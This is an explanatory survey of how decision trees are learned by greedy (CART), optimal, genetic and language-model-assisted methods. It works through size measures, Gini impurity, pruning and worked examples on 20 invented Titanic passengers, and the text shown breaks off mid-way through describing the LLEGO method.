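# Decision trees as transparent models: accuracy and size under greedy, optimal, genetic and gradient-based learning

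## What a decision tree is and how its size and accuracy are measured

A decision tree is a model that reaches a prediction through a short series of questions about a case. Each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. Methods for building such trees from data date back to 1963 (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024, *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*), and people still use them widely on tabular data, where each row describes a case (a patient, a loan application) and each column gives one feature of it (blood pressure, age). The models that predict best on such data usually combine hundreds of trees, which is too many for a person to read. A person can in principle read all of a single tree, which matters in medicine, finance and law, where somebody may have to justify a decision.

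*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) gives a small example, a tree with three tests for deciding whether a bank should approve a credit application. The tree first checks whether the applicant already has a loan with the bank and, if so, predicts refusal. It also predicts refusal if the applicant has no loan but has a balance below 10,354.5. For the remaining applicants, it predicts approval for those older than 26.5 and refusal for those who are younger.

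A 24-year-old applicant with no existing loan and a balance of 14,000 passes the first two questions, fails the third and is refused credit. The path through the tree is also the explanation, because it shows that the applicant had no loan and enough money but was too young. It also shows what would have changed the outcome, since the same applicant would get the credit at 27.

Each question is a *split*, which sends a case to one of two branches. Each end point is a *leaf*, which holds a prediction. Splits and leaves are the tree's *nodes*, and the node at the top is the *root*. The *depth* is the number of splits on the longest path from the root to a leaf. The loan tree has three splits, four leaves, seven nodes and a depth of three.

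### Kinds of split

All three splits in the loan tree are *axis-aligned*, meaning each compares one feature with one threshold. On a chart with balance on one axis and age on the other, such a split is a line parallel to an axis, and each leaf is a rectangle. All cases in a rectangle get the same prediction.

An *oblique* split compares a weighted sum of several features with a threshold, for example 0.002 × balance + 1.5 × age ≥ 60. Its boundary is a slanted line, which can replace a staircase of axis-aligned splits. But the split is harder to interpret, because the reader has to make sense of a quantity that adds money to years. Marton notes that this gets harder as more features enter the sum.

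The loan tree is also a *hard* tree, because each case goes down exactly one branch at each split. A *soft* tree sends each case down both branches, with weights that add up to one. Soft trees usually have oblique splits as well. Each split computes a weighted sum of the features and converts it to a number p between 0 and 1. One branch gets the weight p and the other gets 1 − p. The weight of a leaf is the product of the branch weights along its path, and the tree's prediction is the weighted average of the predictions at all its leaves.

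Suppose a soft version of the loan tree gave an applicant weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 on the three branches that lead to approval. The approving leaf would then have a weight of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 0.22. The three refusing leaves would have weights of 0.10, 0.36 and about 0.32. The tree would refuse the loan because these three weights add up to about 0.78, so no single path would account for the decision.

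### Measures of size

People measure the size of a tree by its depth, its number of leaves or its total number of nodes. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) emphasizes the number of leaves because each leaf corresponds to one if-then rule, so a tree with 34 leaves is a list of 34 rules, exactly one of which applies to any case.

If every split has two branches, a tree with L leaves has L − 1 splits and 2L − 1 nodes, whatever its shape. A tree with N nodes therefore has (N + 1)/2 leaves. This follows from how trees grow. The smallest tree is a single leaf, with a depth of zero, and each new split replaces one leaf with a split and two leaves below it, adding one split and one leaf.

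A tree of depth d has at most 2^d leaves, because each extra level can at most double their number.

| Depth | Most splits | Most leaves | Most nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| 4 | 15 | 16 | 31 |
| 5 | 31 | 32 | 63 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1,024 | 2,047 |

Many trees have far fewer leaves than their depth allows. The loan tree has a depth of three but only four leaves, because it is a chain, in which one branch of every split leads directly to a leaf. Two trees with the same number of rules can therefore differ greatly in the length of their longest rule. A chain with 16 leaves has a depth of 15, while a full tree with 16 leaves has a depth of four.

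Studies measure tree size differently, so their figures can't always be compared directly. Marton counts all nodes, while van der Linden and colleagues mostly count leaves. In Marton's benchmark, trees learned by CART, a standard method, have an average of 67 nodes on datasets with two classes, of which 34 are leaves.

*Falling Trees* (2026) measures how much work a typical prediction takes, which none of these totals shows. It uses the expected number of decisions for a randomly drawn case. If 40 of 100 loan applicants stop at the first question, 30 at the second and 30 at the third, the average is 1.9 decisions, although the tree's depth is three. This average depends on who applies as well as on the tree.

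A fair comparison of tree size also requires both trees to use the same kind of split. *Literati* (2026) describes trees whose splits can apply a more elaborate function than a single threshold. On the Rice dataset, such a tree with 20 leaves matched the training accuracy of an ordinary tree with 40. It has half as many rules, but each condition in them can take longer to read. Depth is similarly hard to compare when splits can have more than two branches. *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026) explores such splits because the ceiling of 2^d leaves restricts what a shallow tree with two branches per split can express.

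### Accuracy, overfitting and tuning

*Accuracy* is the share of cases for which the tree predicts the right class. A learner builds the tree from *training data*, and a tree with enough leaves can memorise them. Researchers therefore set some cases aside as *test data* and measure accuracy on those. Marton trains on 80% of each dataset and tests on the other 20%. Van der Linden and colleagues split each dataset into five parts and use each part once as the test set, which gives five scores.

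Accuracy can be misleading when one class is rare. One of Marton's datasets, on cervical cancer, has 55 cases in one class and 803 in the other. A tree with a single leaf that always predicts the larger class is right 94% of the time, but it is useless because it finds none of the 55 cases. *Macro F1* gives such a tree a low score. It is calculated from the precision and recall of each class. Precision is the share of the cases assigned to the class that belong there, and recall is the share of the cases in the class that the tree found. The F1 score of the class is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro F1 is the plain average over the classes, so the 55 cases count as much as the 803.

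The single leaf gets an F1 of 0.97 on the large class and zero on the small one, so its macro F1 is 0.48. The four learners that Marton ran on this dataset scored only slightly higher, between 0.488 and 0.521 on test data. Accuracy alone could have made these poor results look good.

A tree *overfits* when it fits accidents of its training data that do not recur in new cases. One example comes from the Echocardiogram dataset, where the task is to predict whether a patient survives the year after a heart attack. In Marton's benchmark, the CART trees for this dataset had about 19 leaves on average and scored a macro F1 of 0.981 on the training data but 0.555 on the test data, not far from the score of guessing by coin toss.

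The usual remedies all keep the tree smaller. Google's *Overfitting and pruning*, a page from an online course, lists a maximum depth, a minimum number of training examples per leaf, and *pruning*, which means removing branches after the tree has grown. Another remedy is a *size penalty*, an amount the learner adds to the training error for every extra leaf or node. Apart from making a tree easier to read, limiting its size protects accuracy on new cases up to a point. Beyond that point, the tree becomes too coarse and misses real patterns.

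The point differs between datasets, so researchers find it by *tuning*, which means trying several settings and keeping the one that does best on cases the learner has not seen. The usual method is five-fold cross-validation. Researchers divide the training data into five parts, build a tree with a given size limit on four of them, and score it on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been used once for scoring. They average the five scores for each candidate limit, then build the final tree on all the training data using the limit with the best average. They do not use the test data for tuning, because choosing a limit to suit those data would inflate the final score.

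Tuning can decide a comparison between learners. Van der Linden and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of this kind and found that researchers had often tuned the methods incorrectly or not at all.

### What "transparent" means

A tree is transparent only in the sense that a person can inspect the whole model and see the path that led to each prediction. The loan tree rejects every applicant who is 26 or younger, whatever their balance. Transparency lets a reader notice that rule and object to it, but does not make the rule fair or correct.

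A tree can meet one half of this definition without the other, because a person may be able to trace each prediction in a tree that is too large to understand as a whole. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reserves the strictest sense of transparency for a model that a person can contemplate all at once and could work through by hand in reasonable time. He notes that the total size of a tree may grow much faster than the length of the path that a single case follows. In a full tree of depth ten, any one prediction takes ten comparisons, which a patient reader can check in a minute or two, but the whole model has 1,023 splits.

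Lipton also describes a weaker sense, in which each part of a model has an intuitive meaning. A large tree can keep that property if its features mean something to the reader. But under the strict sense, he concludes that trees are not intrinsically interpretable and that a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) similarly holds that a system of simple rules fails the strict test if it has too many rules. Van der Linden and colleagues call trees comprehensible "provided the trees are small", and Billa et al. (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, warn that overly large trees can be harder to interpret.

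The claim that a decision tree is transparent only while it is small therefore needs testing. The definitions set no size limit. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" time is subjective, and *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) lists the number of different features among the things to limit, along with nodes and depth. According to *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction*, no single measure fully captures interpretability, because it also depends on the reader and the use. In practice, researchers often use the number of leaves as a stand-in for readability. Only experiments with people can show whether it is a good one.

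The accuracy lost by keeping a tree small depends partly on the method that builds it. There are four main families of methods. A *greedy learner*, such as CART, picks the split that looks best at each node and never revises it. An *optimal learner* returns a tree with a guarantee that no other tree has a better training score under the same size limit or size penalty. A *genetic learner* combines and mutates trees in a population and keeps the fitter ones. A *gradient-based learner* starts from a complete tree and adjusts all its splits and leaves together, in many small steps that reduce the error.

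## How greedy and optimal learners search for a tree

CART, short for Classification and Regression Trees, dates from 1984 and is still the most widely used greedy learner. It grows a tree from the root down. At each node, it tries every available split on the training cases that reached that node, keeps the one that leaves the classes least mixed, and repeats the process on each branch. An optimal learner can evaluate the same splits on the same data, but it scores each one by the best complete tree that could follow it.

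### Growing a tree with CART

CART measures how mixed a node is by its *Gini impurity*, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares:

Gini = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

The Gini impurity of a node is the chance that two cases drawn at random from it, with replacement, belong to different classes. It is zero when all cases share a class, and with two classes it peaks at 0.5, when each class makes up half the node. The *gain* of a split is the impurity of the node minus the average impurity of its two branches, weighted by the number of cases in each.

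Marton works through the method on 20 invented Titanic passengers, each described by age, whether the fare was low or high, and whether the passenger survived. Seven survived and 13 died, so the impurity at the root is 1 − (7/20)² − (13/20)² = 0.455.

CART next lists the candidate splits. Fare has only one. For age, CART only has to try the midpoint between each pair of neighbouring ages, because every threshold between the same two neighbours divides the passengers in the same way. It sorts the passengers by age, then moves them one at a time from one group to the other and updates the class counts, so a single pass scores every threshold. Van der Linden and colleagues describe learning a greedy tree as about as fast as sorting the data.

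Marton's 20 passengers yield 19 age thresholds and the fare split. Four of these candidates show the range:

| Split at the root | Survivors in each branch | Average impurity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 18.5 | 3 of 4 younger, 4 of 16 older | 0.375 | 0.080 |
| Age 56 | 6 of 13 younger, 1 of 7 older | 0.409 | 0.046 |
| Age 81.5 | 6 of 19 younger, 1 of 1 older | 0.411 | 0.044 |
| Fare | 4 of 11 low, 3 of 9 high | 0.455 | 0.000 |

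The split at age 18.5 is the best, so CART makes it the root. CART then repeats the procedure in each branch. Among the four younger passengers, the three with a low fare survived and the six-year-old with a high fare died, so a split on fare separates survivors from deaths perfectly. Among the 16 older passengers, the best split is at age 81.5, which isolates an 83-year-old survivor. Its gain is 0.075, against 0.031 for fare. CART then splits the remaining 15 passengers, three of whom survived, on fare. All seven with a low fare died, while three of the eight with a high fare survived.

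The tree stops there because Marton capped the depth at three. CART also stops at a node when all its cases belong to one class or when no split can separate them further, and users can require a minimum number of cases in each leaf. Each leaf predicts the most common class among its cases. The tree has four splits and five leaves and classifies 17 of the 20 passengers correctly. It misclassifies the high-fare survivors aged 45, 46 and 55.

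### Why greedy learners do not count errors

Both leaves of the last of those splits predict death, so the tree makes three errors on these 15 passengers with or without it. CART made the split because it lowered impurity from 0.32 to 0.25. With two more levels, the split would have helped reduce the errors, since two further age splits would isolate the three survivors in the high-fare group. A greedy learner that scored splits by their errors would have had no reason to make this one.

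A split can separate the classes better without reducing the number of errors. Suppose a node holds 100 cases, 20 of them positive. As a leaf, it predicts "negative" and makes 20 errors. A split sends 50 cases with 2 positives one way and 50 cases with 18 positives the other. Both branches still predict "negative", so they make 2 + 18 = 20 errors, even though positives are nine times as common in the second branch as in the first. Gini impurity does fall, from 0.32 to 0.269, which is the average of the two branches' impurities, 0.077 and 0.461.

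The difference comes from the shapes of the two measures. If p is the share of positives in a leaf, the leaf's error rate is the smaller of p and 1 − p. Plotted against p, the error rate rises in a straight line until p = 0.5, then falls in a straight line. The share of positives in a node is the weighted average of the shares in its branches. When both branches fall on the same straight segment, the weighted average of their error rates therefore equals the node's error rate.

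Gini impurity with two classes is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of one class. This curve is *strictly concave*, which means that the average of two different points on it always lies below the curve. Any split whose branches have different class shares therefore has a positive gain. Entropy, the measure used in the C4.5 family of greedy learners, has the same property.

Even a concave impurity measure shows no gain when a split leaves the class shares unchanged. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (Zou, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example. Four cases cover every combination of two yes/no features, and a case is positive if exactly one of its features is "yes". Splitting on either feature puts one positive and one negative case in each branch, so the gain is zero under any impurity measure, and a greedy learner cannot tell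 the two features from useless ones. Yet splitting on one feature and then on the other classifies all four cases correctly.

An optimal learner does not need a stand-in measure, because it scores complete trees and can count their errors directly. Van der Linden and colleagues therefore treat strict concavity as a limitation imposed by greedy search, not a virtue of Gini impurity or entropy. They add that greedy learners need a new stand-in for every new goal, such as a fairness constraint or unequal costs for different errors, and that good stand-ins have been hard to find.

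### Cutting the tree back

Since a weak split can prepare the way for a strong one, stopping at the first weak split is risky. CART's usual answer is to grow a large tree and then remove the branches that did not earn their place. The method, *cost-complexity pruning*, puts a price α on each leaf and looks for the cheapest version of the tree:

cost = training errors + α × number of leaves

CART prunes a tree by replacing branches with single leaves. Collapsing a split and everything below it into one leaf adds errors but reduces the number of leaves. The extra errors divided by the reduction in leaves gives the penalty per leaf at which the collapse breaks even. CART collapses the branch with the lowest break-even penalty, recalculates the rest, and continues until only the root is left. This gives a series of ever smaller trees, each contained in the one before.

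In the Titanic tree, pruning first removes the fare split among the 15 older passengers, because this saves a leaf and adds no errors. The tree then has four leaves and three errors. The split at age 81.5 and the fare split among the young are next, tied at one added error per leaf removed. Without them, only the root split remains, with two leaves and five errors. Removing the root split adds two errors and saves one leaf. So the four-leaf tree has the lowest sum of errors and α per leaf when α is between 0 and 1, the two-leaf tree when α is between 1 and 2, and a single leaf when α is above 2. CART chooses α by cross-validation.

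Pruning can only take away what greedy growth put there. No value of α turns the Titanic tree into one that starts with fare.

### What an optimal learner minimizes

An optimal learner starts from a goal for the whole tree. In the form that Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, set out, it looks for the tree within a maximum depth that has the lowest value of

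share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

The size penalty λ works like α, except that it is added to the share of cases misclassified instead of the number. With λ = 0.05, each additional leaf of a tree for the 20 passengers must prevent one error to offset its penalty. CART's tree would have a penalized error of 3/20 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.40, the same as a single leaf that predicts death for everyone. A perfect tree with six leaves would have a penalized error of 0.30.

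Other optimal learners leave out the penalty and minimize errors under a hard limit on depth or on the number of splits. Either way, the user has to choose the setting, and a poor choice can hurt the result. Van der Linden and colleagues point to earlier experiments that set λ to 1/16 to keep trees to at most 16 leaves. With that λ, the error plus penalty is 1 even for a flawless tree with 16 leaves, while for a single leaf it is at most 0.5 + 1/16 when there are two classes. The setting therefore ruled out many good trees with well under 16 leaves.

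### Searching without trying every tree

Finding the best tree is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every data set. Trying every tree is impractical even on small problems. A full tree of depth three has seven splits, and with 20 candidates for each, there are 20⁷, or about 1.3 billion, ways to choose them.

The fastest optimal learners rely on *dynamic programming*, which solves a large problem by combining the solutions of smaller ones. Once the root split is fixed, the best left subtree does not depend on what happens on the right. Writing E(D, d) for the fewest errors that any tree of depth d can make on a set of cases D, this gives

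E(D, 0) = errors of a single leaf on D

E(D, d) = the minimum, over all splits, of E(left part, d − 1) + E(right part, d − 1)

A node can also remain a leaf if no split improves on it. For depth three and 20 candidate splits, the formula requires evaluating 20 splits at the root, 20 in each of the two branches every root split creates, and 20 in each of the two branches every second-level split creates. That comes to 32,000 evaluations at the bottom level, instead of evaluating 1.3 billion trees.

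On the Titanic data, the formula shows that CART's first split leads to an avoidable error. With age 18.5 at the root, a single fare split classifies the younger passengers without error, but the best depth-two tree for the 16 older passengers still makes one mistake, for a total of 0 + 1 = 1. It cannot separate two 45-year-olds, one who paid a high fare and survived and one who paid a low fare and died, without misclassifying someone else. With fare at the root, both branches can reach zero errors, so the optimal learner chooses that split, which CART ranked near the bottom.

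*Caching* also reduces the work. The learner stores the answer for each set of cases and remaining depth, because different sequences of splits often lead to the same set. The eight passengers who are older than 18.5 and paid a low fare form the same group whether the tree splits on age or fare first, so the learner needs to solve that group only once for each remaining depth.

The other device is *branch and bound*. For each subproblem, the learner keeps an upper bound, which is the loss of the best tree found so far, and a lower bound, which no tree can beat. As Babbar and colleagues describe, the first upper bound is the loss of a single leaf, which is its errors plus λ. Any tree with a split has at least two leaves, so its loss is at least 2λ. If a leaf's errors are no more than λ, no split can improve on it and the search there ends. Higher up, if the lower bounds for the two branches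 of one split add up to more than the upper bounds for the branches of another, the learner can discard the first split without solving its branches completely.

### Three trees for the same passengers

Marton also tried an intermediate method, *lookahead*, which chooses a split by its effect one step further on. The three trees had the same depth limit:

| Learner | Root split | Splits | Leaves | Errors | Training accuracy |
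|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CART | Age 18.5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 85% |
| CART with lookahead | Age 18.5 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 90% |
| Optimal | Fare | 5 | 6 | 0 | 100% |

Lookahead keeps age at the root but splits the older passengers on fare next. This leaves room for a split at age 38.5 among those with a high fare, so the tree predicts survival for the three survivors CART misclassified, but also for two people who died. The optimal tree splits on fare once, at the root, and on age four times. It predicts survival for low-fare passengers younger than 18.5 or older than 81.5, and for high-fare passengers aged between 38.5 and 55.5.

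The improvement comes from splitting on fare first. With age at the root, the lookahead tree has to split on fare separately in both branches, which uses up a split and a level of depth. A split on fare alone gains almost nothing because low-fare and high-fare passengers survived at similar rates. But age is related to survival differently in the two groups, and only a learner that evaluates splits beyond the first can detect this.

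Marton designed the data set to make the learners differ, so the size of the gap doesn't show how much they would differ on ordinary data. The perfect score also applies only to these 20 people. Marton drew the outcomes at random, with a 60% chance of survival for passengers aged 20 or under who paid a high fare and a 20% chance for everyone else. The only passenger in the 60% group is the six-year-old, who died. The optimal tree's rules about the young, the middle-aged and the very old therefore fit chance outcomes. For new passengers generated the same way, always predicting death would be right about 73% of the time, CART's tree about 65% and the optimal tree about 60%. So an optimal learner needs a well-chosen size limit at least as much as CART does.

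### From general solvers to specialized algorithms

Interest in optimal trees grew after 2017, when Dimitris Bertsimas and Jack Dunn expressed the whole task as a *mixed-integer program*, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their whole-number variables record whether each node splits, which feature it uses and which way every case goes. A general-purpose solver then minimizes the errors plus a size penalty. As Marton notes, this formulation makes it easy to add requirements, such as a minimum number of cases in each leaf. But the number of variables grows with the number of cases, and the solver makes no use of the structure of trees.

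Specialized algorithms exploit that structure. *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound* (Brita, van der Linden and Demirović, 2025) traces their development from DL8 (2007), a dynamic-programming method. Its successor, DL8.5 (2020), added branch and bound and better caching. GOSDT (2020) minimizes errors plus a penalty per leaf and introduced new lower bounds. MurTree (2022) has a fast routine for subtrees of depth two, where most of the computation takes place, and lets users limit the number of splits. STreeD (2023) extends the approach to objectives other than accuracy, and van der Linden and colleagues use it for most of their experiments.

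All four successors of DL8 need yes/no features, so numeric data must first undergo *binarization*. For age, this means replacing one column with several, such as "older than 30" and "older than 50". Marton kept every possible threshold for the 20 passengers, which loses nothing but would produce 999 columns for a feature with 1,000 different values. Van der Linden and colleagues use about ten thresholds per numeric feature, placed at evenly spaced ranks in the data. The resulting tree is optimal only among trees that use those thresholds, so CART, which can put a threshold anywhere, could in principle achieve a better training score at the same depth.

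Quant-BnB (2022) was the first specialized method to search numeric features directly, but it stops at depth three. ConTree, introduced by Brita and colleagues, searches deeper trees by using the order of the values. If a threshold moves past k cases, only those k cases change branches, so the lowest achievable number of errors can change by at most k.

This allows ConTree to rule out whole ranges of thresholds after testing one. In an example from Brita and colleagues, six cases leave four possible thresholds, at 0.45, 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9. The best tree that splits at 0.75 makes two more errors than the best tree found so far. Moving the threshold to 0.6 or 0.9 shifts only one case to the other side of the split, which can remove at most one error, so neither can match the best tree. Only 0.45, which shifts three cases, is still worth testing. ConTree starts in the middle of the range and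 works outward from the thresholds it has eliminated. The most effective of its three pruning rules removed 99.6% of the calls to its depth-two routine on average.

### How far optimal search reaches

Brita and colleagues timed several methods on 16 data sets with a limit of four hours. Their implementation of the 2017 mixed-integer program did not finish proving a single depth-two tree optimal. ConTree needed at most 0.3 seconds for each. At depth three it was on average 63 times faster than Quant-BnB. The difficulty returns with each additional level, as ConTree's times in seconds show:

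| Data set | Training cases | Features | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilt | 4,339 | 5 | under 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Skin | 196,045 | 3 | 0.1 | 10 | 211 |
| Rice | 3,048 | 7 | 0.1 | 12 | 2,215 |
| Avila | 10,430 | 10 | 0.1 | 24 | 4,195 |
| Magic | 15,216 | 10 | 0.3 | 60 | over 14,400 |

At depth four, ConTree finished 12 of the 16 data sets. The number of cases is a poor predictor of running time, since Skin has 64 times as many cases as Rice but takes a tenth as long. On three of the four data sets that Brita and colleagues followed closely, the search found a good tree early and spent most of its time confirming that no better one existed. Users can shorten the search by accepting a tree that is provably within 1% of the optimum, which cut the time for Rice from 37 minutes to about four.

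Van der Linden and colleagues timed STreeD on synthetic data with yes/no features. At depth four, it remained practical up to about 250 features with 100,000 cases, or 150 features with a million, but 300 features with 100,000 cases took more than two hours. At ten thresholds per numeric column, 250 yes/no features correspond to about 25 columns. Running time grows in proportion to the number of cases but much faster with the number of features and the size of the tree. Van der Linden and colleagues therefore recommend preparing a few meaningful features first, and they consider trees beyond depth five hard to learn optimally.

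The guarantee of optimality has also drawn criticism. *Foundational theory for optimal decision tree problems. I. Algorithmic and geometric foundation* (He, 2025) argues that many papers in this field prove that their bounds are valid without proving that the algorithm covers every possible tree. Even with valid bounds, such a search could skip the best tree for another reason. The paper reports that Quant-BnB and ConTree, which supposedly solve the same problem, returned trees with clearly different training scores on the same data. At least one of them must have missed the optimum, unless they define the problem differently.

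He is suspicious of Quant-BnB because a function in its code counts fewer possible trees than must exist by his own analysis. He criticizes the ConTree paper for defining the problem informally, and presents his own algorithm as a formal proof of its result. The dispute is a reason to check a claim of optimality with a second solver when the guarantee matters, but it does not undermine optimal search itself.

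A correct solver may have several equally good answers to choose from. In the low-fare branch of the Titanic tree, the oldest of the young survivors is 13 and the next-oldest passenger is 24, so every threshold between those ages gives the same perfect training score. However, the prediction for a new passenger aged 20 depends on which threshold the solver picks.

### Methods between greedy and optimal

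On the Titanic data, searching only over the root split would have been enough. If the root splits on fare and CART chooses the remaining splits, the tree reaches the same perfect classification with five splits. Several recent methods generalize this by searching extensively near the top of the tree, where each split affects many cases, and choosing splits greedily near the bottom.

SPLIT, by Babbar and colleagues, has a setting for how many levels to search exactly. With a total depth of five and an exact search of two levels, it considers every combination of splits in the top two levels and completes each one with greedy subtrees. During this search it treats the score of each greedy subtree as final, so branch and bound has only a shallow tree to explore. After choosing the best top levels, SPLIT returns to the groups of cases below them, of which there are at most four, and replaces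 their greedy subtrees with optimal ones. Babbar and colleagues report that SPLIT runs more than 100 times faster than fully optimal methods.

Older lookahead methods also searched a few levels ahead, but they minimized impurity at that depth and sometimes produced a worse tree than plain greedy search. SPLIT compares complete trees by errors plus the size penalty. Babbar and colleagues prove that, on the training data, SPLIT never scores worse than a greedy tree grown with entropy under the same constraints. Their faster variant, LicketySPLIT, searches only one level. It completes the tree greedily below each candidate split, fixes the best split and repeats the process in each branch.

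Another approach keeps the optimality guarantee but changes the search order. Kiossou, Schaus and Nijssen (2026), in *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features*, observe that ConTree fully optimizes the left side of a tree before starting on the right. If the user stops it early, the best tree so far may be lopsided and less accurate than a greedy one. Their version, CA-ConTree, ranks features and thresholds by Gini impurity and tries the top-ranked choices first. It then allows a limited number of departures from that ranking and raises the limit each round.

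At the root of the Titanic tree, fare ranks second of two features, so choosing it takes one departure, and the search would reach the perfect tree as soon as it allowed one departure. Given enough time, CA-ConTree loosens its limits until it has covered every tree, and its answer is then optimal. Such a method is called *anytime* because the user can stop it at any point and have a usable tree, which it keeps improving as it runs.

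The moving-horizon method of Zou and colleagues is meant for deep trees on very large data sets. It begins with a CART tree. At the root, it tries alternative splits, uses CART to build the subtrees below each, and keeps the combination with the fewest errors. It then works down the tree, repeating this search at every node that has room for at least two levels of splits. A depth-four tree takes at most seven searches, and a depth-eight tree at most 127.

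The method replaces a subtree only when the new one makes fewer errors, so the final tree never has more training errors than the CART tree it started from. The final tree is provably optimal only at depth two, where a simple scan finds the best remaining split in each branch. For deeper trees, the rule for skipping thresholds is no longer justified, because ConTree's version of the rule depends on knowing the best possible subtree on each side, and a CART subtree may not be the best.

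In return, the computation grows roughly with the square of the depth, whereas in exact search it multiplies with each level. Zou and colleagues trained trees of depth eight on data sets of up to 60 million cases. A tree of that depth can have 256 leaves, so the ability to train deeper trees is more useful for accuracy on large data sets than for producing a tree that someone can read in full.

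## How genetic and gradient-based learners search for a tree

Greedy and optimal learners build a tree by choosing from a list of candidate splits. Genetic and gradient-based learners start with complete trees, often random ones, and repeatedly change them. Neither of these last two approaches guarantees the best tree, but both can change the root after choosing the splits below it, which CART never does.

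### Evolving a population of trees

A genetic learner keeps a *population* of trees, often several hundred. In each round, or *generation*, it makes new trees from existing ones, gives each a score called its *fitness*, and selects which trees to keep. The fitness usually combines accuracy on the training data with a penalty for size.

New trees come from two operations. *Crossover* swaps randomly chosen subtrees between two parent trees. *Mutation* randomly changes a single tree, for example by replacing the feature or threshold in one split. On the Titanic data, two trees might both split on fare, with one classifying low-fare passengers well and the other classifying high-fare passengers well. The right swap produces a tree that does both. Most swaps work less well, because a subtree that suits high-fare passengers is of little use under the low-fare branch.

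*evtree* (Grubinger, Zeileis and Pfeiffer, 2014) describes a genetic learner for the statistics language R. *Distilling interpretable causal trees from causal forests* (2024) explains that the learner starts with a population of trees whose splits are completely random, then applies one randomly chosen operation to every tree in each iteration. For example, one operation adds a random split to a leaf, and another removes two leaves with the same parent, which then becomes a leaf.

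The new tree then competes only with its parent, and the fitter of the two stays in the population. This keeps near-copies of one good tree from quickly filling the population. The search ends when the best 5% of the trees have not changed for 100 iterations, but not before iteration 1,000. The user can also set a maximum number of iterations.

Grubinger and colleagues call evtree's trees globally optimal. *Optimal Sparse Regression Trees* (2022) objects that evtree computes no bounds, so it cannot guarantee an optimal tree or tell whether it has already found one. Some of evtree's trees may be optimal, but they lack the guarantee that the term implies for optimal learners.

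GeneticTree, a similar Python package, began as a bachelor's thesis at Warsaw University of Technology, according to its GitHub page. According to its description on PyPI, the Python package index, its trees should be smaller than greedy ones and about as accurate. That description was written before the first working release, so the claim is an aim rather than a finding.

Users of GeneticTree must choose the number of trees, the number of generations and the probabilities of crossover and mutation. In *GradTree*, Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2023) tuned these settings on 36 datasets. The best settings varied by dataset, with population sizes from 50 to 500 trees and mutation probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9.

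The search also takes a lot of computation. With 500 trees and 500 generations, the learner scores up to 250,000 trees, each on all the training cases. Marton points out that the time per tree does not depend on the number of features. But with more features, a random mutation is less likely to pick a useful feature, so the search may need more generations.

### How the penalty sets the size

A simple fitness function shows the effect of the size penalty. Suppose the learner minimizes the same kind of cost as CART's pruning, the number of training errors plus a price w for each leaf. Four trees for the 20 passengers would then compare as follows:

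| Tree | Leaves | Errors | Cost at w = 0.5 | Cost at w = 1.5 | Cost at w = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single leaf | 1 | 7 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| Split at age 18.5 only | 2 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| CART's tree after pruning one split | 4 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| GeneticTree's tree | 6 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 16 |

The tree with six leaves is the fittest when the penalty is 0.5 errors per leaf. The tree with two leaves is the fittest at a penalty of 1.5, and the single leaf is the fittest at 2.5.

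When Marton and colleagues switched off GeneticTree's penalty on tree size, its average tree on two-class datasets grew from 7 nodes to 1,600, and test scores rose slightly. Without the penalty, a useless branch does not worsen a tree's score, so the search does not select against it. The small trees that GeneticTree normally returns are therefore mostly a result of the penalty rather than of genetic search itself.

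The penalty can also block progress. Splitting the 20 passengers on fare leaves seven errors, as many as a single leaf makes, and adds the penalty for another leaf. Because evtree compares a new tree with its parent, it would keep the single leaf over a tree that added only this split. Random starting trees help because some already split on fare, and later mutations can add the age splits that make the fare split useful.

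### The genetic tree for the 20 passengers

Marton ran GeneticTree on the Titanic data with a depth limit of three, as for the other learners. The resulting tree has five splits and six leaves and classifies 19 of the 20 passengers correctly (95%). It splits on fare at the root, as the optimal tree does. It predicts survival for low-fare passengers younger than 13.5 or older than 80.5, and for high-fare passengers aged between 29.5 and 55.5.

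The one error comes from the age threshold of 29.5. Among the high-fare passengers, those aged 29 and 32 died and the next-oldest, aged 45, survived, so this threshold wrongly groups the 32-year-old with the survivors. The threshold should lie between 32 and 45, and the optimal tree puts it at 38.5.

Marton explains that GeneticTree generates its thresholds at random, whereas CART and the optimal learner choose from thresholds derived from the data. One more mutation could have corrected the error, but only by changing this split and finding a suitable number. If the learner drew ages evenly between 6 and 83, the ages of the youngest and oldest passengers, about one draw in six would fall between 32 and 45.

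Two other thresholds also differ from the optimal tree's, at 13.5 instead of 18.5 and 80.5 instead of 81.5. Neither difference affects the training score, but the first would change the prediction for a new 16-year-old passenger with a low fare.

### Crossover and mutation by a language model

Ordinary genetic operations ignore what the features mean and which parts of a tree work well. Liu, Huynh and van der Schaar (2025), in *Decision Tree Induction Through LLMs via Semantically-Aware Evolution*, replace these operations with requests to a large language model. Their method, LLEGO, starts with 25 CART trees, each grown on a random sample a quarter the size of the training data, and runs for 25 generations.

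Each request describes the prediction task and the features and writes out four existing trees as text. For crossover, LLEGO draws the four parents at random but favours the fitter ones, and it lists each tree with its fitness. It then asks the language model for a new tree with a specific target fitness:

target = best parent + α × (best parent − worst parent)

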